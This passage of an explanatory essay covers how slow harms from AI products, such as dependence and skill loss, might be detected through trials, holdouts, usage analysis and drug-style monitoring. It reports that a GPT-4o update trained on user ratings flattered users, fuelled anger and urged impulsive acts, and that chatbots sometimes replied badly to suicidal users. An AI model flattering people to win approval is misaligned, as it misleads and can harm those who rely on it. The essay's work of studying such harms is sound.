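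Either measurement would then need validation in randomized experiments long enough to show the real outcome, which is the expensive part. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected advice from 26 experts, most of them from online platforms such as Netflix and Pinterest. They write that an index learned only from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as it has components, so five measurements require at least five experiments. An index also works best for products similar to those it was developed on, so one that predicts skill loss from a coding assistant may be useless for a companion chatbot.

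No early measure seems to have been validated yet as a surrogate for AI dependence or skill loss. Until one is, a good early result on a plausible measure is encouraging but can't replace a longer trial.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A surrogate can be reasonable until a company starts to optimise for it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one such case, an update to GPT-4o that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

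Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results and user response more weight than the expert testers' impressions, and released the model.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On April 28 it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for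 how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The user test measured whether people liked the new version, and the update had partly trained the model to be liked. A longer test of the same kind might have been no better, since people can go on liking flattery. A thumbs-up button doesn't record how people seek advice or how satisfied they are with their real-life social interactions, both of which sycophantic AI affected in a three-week study cited by Li and colleagues.

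OpenAI caught the problem within days because it was obvious in the replies. A version that flattered people more subtly might have stayed in use for months. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and user tests look good. This process can stop a release over a harm that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover, but it assesses the model's behaviour and not how users are affected afterwards.

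### Pilots that last long enough

Online platforms have the most experience testing changes on users, and their tests are short. Sigerson and colleagues put the typical length at three days to three months. Most of their experts thought this was usually fine, because an effect that is positive at first seldom turns negative later. Researchers at Netflix looked at 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months.

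Tests at Facebook and YouTube favoured worse content at first, but the results reversed over time. Facebook removed some of its clickbait filters for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube ranked sensational videos lower and lost 0.5% of viewing time in the first three weeks, but after three months viewing time was higher than in the comparison group.

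Platforms' experience is also less reassuring about slow harms than it seems, because platforms mostly measure activity and revenue. A companion app that makes people dependent could raise both after two weeks and keep them high for years. The effect would never change sign, so those measures would not show the harm.

#### Randomized delayed access

Many developers already release products in stages, and they can turn a stage into an experiment with little extra work by picking the first users at random from a waiting list. The people still waiting are then a control group. If the first users were volunteers instead, they would differ from everyone else, and the developer would have nobody to compare them with. Everyone on the list gets access eventually, which makes the plan easier to defend than refusing access altogether.

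A year-long version for a product that might erode skills could look like this:

| Month | Early group | Delayed group |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Takes a test without AI, then gets the product | Takes the same test |
| **3, 6 and 9** | Tested without AI | Tested without AI |
| **12** | Tested, then a random half stops using the product | Tested, then gets the product |
| **14** | Both halves tested | No longer a control group |

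The comparison at month 12 shows whether the product has reduced people's skill. The comparison at month 14 shows whether they recover any of that skill after two months without the product, which gives the developer some evidence, before a wider release, of whether the loss can be reversed.

A trial needs roughly 1,600 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. If 63% drop out over the year, as in the survey of Character.AI users, the developer has to recruit about 4,300 for each group. People on the waiting list may also use a rival's assistant in the meantime. If 40% of them do, and it has the same effect, the measured difference shrinks to 60% of the true one and the trial needs nearly three times as many people. Assigning whole schools or hospitals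 instead of individuals can make it easier to limit this use of rival assistants, but it requires a larger trial.

#### How long to wait

A pilot has to run long enough for the harm to appear, with time left to test recovery. Four weeks was enough for attachment to relationship-seeking chatbots to appear, but a year with a two-month break at the end would have been reasonable for the dosimetrists.

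Usually nobody knows in advance how long a harm will take to appear. A developer can estimate this from the mechanism, such as how quickly people lose a similar skill when they stop practising, and add a margin. If the interim tests show that the gap between the groups is still growing at month 12, the trial has ended too early, whatever the size of the gap. If the gap has been flat since month six, a much larger effect in the second year is less likely, though a separate harm could still appear.

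A developer can also replace the model several times in a year. Sigerson and colleagues list such changes among the unsolved problems of long experiments. The changes matter less if the question is whether people should use the product as the developer keeps updating it, which is how most of them will use it.

Few developers will delay releasing a general assistant for 14 months, and for most products they shouldn't have to. They could run the full trial for products designed for daily use by children, patients or trainees, where a lost year of learning is hard to make up. For other products, they could release after a shorter pilot and keep a small group on the waiting list for long-term comparison, as platforms do with holdout groups after a launch.

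## Detecting slow harms after release

When a harm takes longer to appear than the developer's pilot lasts, ordinary users are the first to suffer it, and someone has to notice it after release. Public records of what has gone wrong with AI mostly contain acute incidents, so they are of limited use for finding slow harms.

### How a case gets into the records

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the severity of each case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. MIT points out that its scale rates individual incidents, so it doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. Few such harms get into the database, so a better scale would change little.

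Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database. Each incident number stands for one event, and editors usually add later reports about that event to the same entry. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents and found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions. The submissions were mainly news articles, and most contributors pass on what they happen to read.

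The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a more automated system. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. This works for a sudden event such as a car crash, but a harm that researchers piece together over three years may appear as several unconnected entries or not at all.

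Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then whoever runs the database has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Because the chances of passing multiply, an acute harm with a 90% chance at each filter would reach the database about 53% of the time. A slow harm with a 10% chance at each of the first two filters and a 90% chance at each of the rest would reach it less than 1% of the time.

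Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, adds that relying on journalism favours attention-grabbing cases. She suspects that the database underrepresents "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where people use it. The hospital's planning tool would fit. Some harms, such as the effects on education of overreliance on AI, rarely happen as individual incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, raise the same problem for harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them.

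The databases are still good for learning how AI systems fail, and they give a minimum count. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would bring in some slow harms, though usually years after they began.

### Separating more harm from more use

A rise in reported AI incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become more interested in it. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that coverage of some themes grows while coverage of others fluctuates or declines.

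Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate two quantities for each period: the amount of harm, and exposure, which means the opportunities for that harm to occur. Dividing the first by the second gives the harm per exposure. They then classify the trend:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

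If the evidence is too weak to tell, they call the trend unclassifiable.

Their main example is Americans seeking support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a harm when the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No complete data exist, so they combine several sources. They estimate that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assume that 0.15% of these users have such a conversation each week, because OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives that share for users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From OpenAI's test results, they estimate that the chatbot replied badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

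| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversations about suicide or self-harm** | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| **Conversations with a bad reply** | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| **Share with a bad reply** | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The trend counts as "mitigating" because each conversation became safer, even though the number of bad conversations rose by two thirds. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their estimates, "mitigating" was still the most likely result, at 59%, with a 10% chance that the trend was escalating.

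The totals are probably too high. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The direction of the change is more believable, since much the same exaggeration affects both years. The calculation also applies the 0.15% rate to both years, which is a more serious weakness for detecting slow harms. If chatbots were gradually making more people suicidal, that share would rise, and the calculation wouldn't show it.

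News records would have given very different results. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but three individual cases of suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories.

#### When the harm comes later than the exposure

Comparing this year's harm with this year's exposure can also mislead when the harm takes years to appear. Suppose 1% of an app's new users suffer a harm two years after they start. The app gains 1 million users in its first year, 3 million in its second and 9 million in its third. In year three, 10,000 cases appear, all among people who joined in year one. Dividing those cases by that year's 9 million new users gives a rate of 0.11%, one ninth of the true rate.

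By year five, the cases come from the 9 million people who joined in year three, and the rate reaches 1%. The product now appears to have become nine times as dangerous, though it has not changed. An analyst can avoid this error by grouping people by when they started, which requires records of who used what and when.

### Reading the conversations

Unlike journalists, AI companies have access to users' conversations. In usage analysis, a company runs a classifier over a sample of them to estimate how often a worrying pattern occurs.

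OpenAI published such estimates in October 2025. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible psychosis or mania** | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| **Possible suicidal planning or intent** | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| **Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT** | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

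Some people are in more than one row. OpenAI also says the figures are sensitive to how it measures them, because the signs are so rare. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of users with real signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everyone else. If 700 in a million users have these signs, it would flag 630 of them and about 1,000 other people. Unless the company corrected for the false positives, it would estimate that 0.16% of users have these signs, more than twice the true share of 0.07%.

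These figures do not establish cause, but comparable figures over time would show whether the shares were rising. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations, but it gives no new estimates of the shares. OpenAI had already warned that future measurements might not be comparable with the first ones.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It assessed whether a conversation could distort a user's view of reality, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, a stronger one graded the rest, and the researchers saw summaries instead of the raw text.

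Severe potential to distort reality was the most common of the three severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

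In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, that a user had taken an action out of line with their values. Some users regretted sending messages Claude had drafted as soon as they sent them, but most of those with distorted beliefs went on believing them. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with distorting potential more often than to others, so a company that watches only for complaints would miss many of these cases.

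#### A trend that is hard to read

Sharma and colleagues also looked for change over time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025.

The researchers couldn't explain why the share of rated conversations with distorting potential rose. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. Better models could also have raised the share by reducing other complaints. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 5 with distorting potential and 50 complaints about simple errors. If a new model halves the error complaints, 75 rated conversations remain, and the share with distorting potential rises from 5% to 6.7% even though the number is still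 5.

#### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs record what people do with an AI system but very little of what happens to them afterwards. If someone who has been writing to a chatbot every night stops, nobody can tell from the log alone whether they recovered, moved to a rival service or went into hospital.

Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see a person gradually handing over more decisions over time. Even linked conversations would cover only the time spent with the AI, so they couldn't show whether a programmer could still write code without it. They also count lost skill as disempowerment only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

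Usage analysis is therefore best for finding harmful replies and groups of users who need closer study.

### Following people for years

A cohort study measures the same group of people repeatedly. To detect slow AI harms, researchers would need to test each person's skills without AI, ask about their health and relationships, and record which AI products they use and how much. They would repeat these measurements every year, even after someone stops using AI. They could then estimate how outcomes differ with the kind and length of use, and roughly when the differences appear.

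*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of experts at workshops held by the US standards institute NIST. The experts saw a need for long-term tracking but described it as a burden. One complained that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual ethics rules.

Cohort studies also have the weaknesses of any study without random assignment. Lonely people may be more likely to choose companion apps, and participants who are doing badly may be the first to stop responding. With AI, the comparison group is also disappearing. In a cohort of 10,000 people, half of whom don't use AI, researchers can compare two groups of 5,000. If only 5% don't use it, they have 500 people to compare with 9,500, and the smallest difference they can reliably detect is about 2.3 times as large. Those 500 will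 also be unusual, since some will distrust technology or have no use for AI at work.

Researchers can partly get around this by comparing people who use AI in different ways, such as pupils whose AI tutor gives answers and pupils whose AI tutor gives hints. They can also measure children before heavy AI use begins, but this baseline gets harder to collect each year and can't be collected afterwards.

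#### Keeping some users on the old version

A holdout avoids the problem of self-selection. When a company launches a feature, it keeps a random group of users without the feature, or on the previous version, and compares them with everyone else for as long as it can. Suppose a company adds long-term memory to an assistant and leaves 1% of its users without it for two years. If the company has 100 million users, the holdout is a million people, more than enough to compare usage. To compare skill or loneliness, the company would have to test or survey a few thousand people from each group.

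A holdout measures only the effect of what differs between the groups. If the assistant erodes writing skill equally with and without memory, the comparison shows no harm. As with a waiting list, some people in the holdout group will use a rival product in the meantime, and others may open a second account.

The ethical limits of a holdout depend on what the company withholds. A new convenience is easy to defend withholding, particularly when nobody knows whether it is good for people. It is hard to defend keeping people on a model that responds worse to suicidal users, so everyone should get safety fixes, which make the two versions more alike over time. People should be able to leave the holdout, and an independent body should be able to end it if one group of users is clearly doing worse. Keeping an old model running also costs money, so few holdouts on old versions are likely to last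 for years.

### When a small rise should set off an alarm

Suppose one of these methods produces a monthly figure, such as the number of users per 10,000 who say they can no longer do their work without the assistant. The figure is normally 10, then rises to 12. An alarm set at 13 would never go off, while one triggered by any month above 10 would go off constantly.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better rule for factories in 1954. The cumulative-sum chart adds up small excesses until they are too large to ignore:

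S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is this month's figure and k is a reference value, usually halfway between the normal rate and the rate worth catching. The alarm goes off when S rises above a threshold, h. Because S can't fall below zero, a long run of good months can't offset a later deterioration.

Let k be 11 and h be 5. While the rate is 10, each month would subtract 1, so S stays at zero. Once the rate rises to 12, each month adds 1. S equals the threshold of 5 in the fifth month and exceeds it in the sixth, when the alarm goes off.

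Real figures go up and down by chance. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real rise. The table gives approximate averages for a figure that varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold h | Alarm without noise | Average wait with noise | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | Month 6 | 5 months | 6 years |
| **8** | Month 9 | 8 months | 28 years |
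| **10** | Month 11 | 10 months | 78 years |

If a threshold produces one false alarm every 28 years for each harm, a company that uses it to track 100 separate harms would get one every three or four months. If the monthly figures were twice as noisy, the lowest threshold would produce a false alarm roughly every nine months.

How long a company waits to act should depend on whether the harm is reversible. In the earlier example of an assistant that causes 2,500 lasting cases a month, raising the threshold from 5 to 10 delays the alarm by five months and adds 12,500 lasting cases. If every user recovered, the company could reasonably accept the delay in exchange for fewer false alarms.

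The chart shows that a number changed, but not why. A new classifier that flags 20% more conversations would also move the rate from 10 to 12. If a product has been harmful since its first day, the "normal" rate already includes the harm. Both problems are smaller if the company charts the difference between the main group and a holdout, because a change in measurement affects both groups.

### What drug regulators do

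Medicine has worked on this problem for longer, and drug regulators combine several methods because each misses something.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spontaneous reports** | Doctors and patients report suspected side effects | Most cases go unreported, and nobody knows how many people took the drug | A public form for reporting harm from any AI product |
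| **Registries** | Researchers enrol people who take a drug and follow them | People drop out, and there may be no good comparison group | A register of children who use AI tutors |
| **Required studies after approval** | The regulator orders the company to answer a specific question by a set date | The company may finish late | A two-year study of skills as a condition of release |

Britain set up its national scheme for reporting drug side effects in 1964, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Such schemes work best for rare and striking reactions. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir found that a typical scheme missed about 94% of side effects. Regulators can still find signs of harm without knowing how many people took a drug. If 3% of reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% for all other drugs, the ratio of 3 is a reason to investigate. The same calculation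 could compare reports about different chatbots, though news coverage of one chatbot could easily distort the result.

Required studies are more useful for slow harms because they don't depend on anyone suspecting the cause. In 2007 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to order such studies after a drug is approved, when a safety concern arises.

#### A harm in the next generation

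Diethylstilbestrol (DES), the drug behind the two California lawsuits, shows how poorly suited the usual checks can be to a slow harm. American doctors began prescribing it in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and many continued after a 1953 controlled trial found that it didn't work. In 1971, doctors in Boston described eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with a vaginal cancer that was extremely rare at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. Later that year, the FDA warned doctors against prescribing it in pregnancy.

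The cancer appeared in the daughters of women who took DES, about two decades later, so following the women for a year or two would not have revealed it. The doctors found the link because the cancer was so rare that eight cases stood out, and because mothers or medical records could confirm who had taken the drug. Only about one in 1,000 exposed daughters developed it. DES also made infertility and premature births more likely, but these are common for other reasons, so researchers needed large cohorts and many more years to link them to the drug.

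Most suspected AI harms, such as loneliness, weak writing and a slow start to a career, are also common without AI, so an alert doctor or teacher probably won't notice a cluster. Medical records also don't list AI use the way they list prescriptions. If the effects of today's tutoring products appear in 2045, researchers will need to know who used which product in 2026, and companies may have deleted that information long before.

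### Who could run such a system

A developer can measure use in detail, but only for its own product, and it has a commercial interest in finding no harm. Schools, hospitals and employers hold the records of outcomes. Tracking slow harms requires data on both use and outcomes for the same people.

For each person who agrees to take part, the developer would need to supply the dates and approximate hours of use, the product version and the features switched on. It could leave out the conversation text, which would remove the greatest threat to privacy and make long storage easier to justify. A university or statistics office could then link these records to exam results, skill tests or health data. The FDA's Sentinel system offers a model for doing this without a central database. The FDA sends the same question to insurers and hospitals, which keep their own records and return totals.

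AI companies have started to let outside researchers study how people use their models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams chose their own questions and could publish findings that embarrassed the company. They received only categories and percentages, after a privacy review. This protected users, but the researchers couldn't check whether the model had sorted a conversation correctly, and Anthropic found the process slow and hard to expand. Aggregated data from two months also can't show how individual users change over years.

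In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This is a useful precedent, but Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise in assessing what frontier models can do. For slow harms, it would need epidemiologists and people who know how to test a pupil or a radiographer.

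A public body is best placed to coordinate the work, because it can require the same measurements from competing companies and continue after one of them closes. Voluntary sharing is unlikely to be enough, because much of the relevant information is proprietary and the experts whom Rao and colleagues consulted described weak incentives to report incidents. Legal reporting deadlines don't solve this, since they start only when a company suspects a link between its system and a harm.

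### Deciding in advance what a finding will lead to

A company that waits for the results before deciding what they mean will find reasons to keep a popular product running. Clinical trials limit this temptation by agreeing on stopping rules at the start and giving an independent board access to the results. A developer could do the same. For an AI tutor with a randomly chosen group of schools still waiting for it, the rules might be:

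| Finding | Response agreed before launch |
|---|---|
| **The chart raises an alarm** | Independent analysts have 30 days to check for errors in the measurement |
| **They confirm that pupils with the tutor do worse without it than the waiting group** | No new schools get the tutor, and current ones switch to a version that only gives hints |
| **After two months without the original tutor, the pupils have caught up** | The company can offer a redesigned version after a new trial |
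| **They have not caught up** | The company withdraws the original tutor for good and pays for extra teaching |
| **The company fails to deliver the data on time** | No new schools get the tutor until it does |

The first response is a check because an alarm doesn't establish a cause. If the suspected harm were irreversible, the company should also stop admitting new schools during those 30 days. Pausing would do little harm if the alarm were false and would prevent further cases if it were real.

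Restricting new use before ending existing use also makes sense where people depend on a product. The dosimetrist who would struggle with her caseload without the planning tool needs time to practise before losing it. A hospital could immediately stop introducing the tool at other sites and let its current staff practise manual planning for a few months while they still have the tool.

The rule about missing data matters most. Without it, a company could sell its product indefinitely by measuring nothing, and only companies that measure carefully would risk having to withdraw theirs. The threshold and measurement method must also stay fixed unless the independent analysts approve a change. Otherwise, the company could redefine the harm after seeing the first bad figures.

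None of this works once the weights are public, so a developer who plans to rely on such rules has to keep control of the model until the results are available. For a hosted product, a buyer can write the rules into the contract without waiting for legislation. A school authority could do this when buying an AI tutor for 50,000 pupils.
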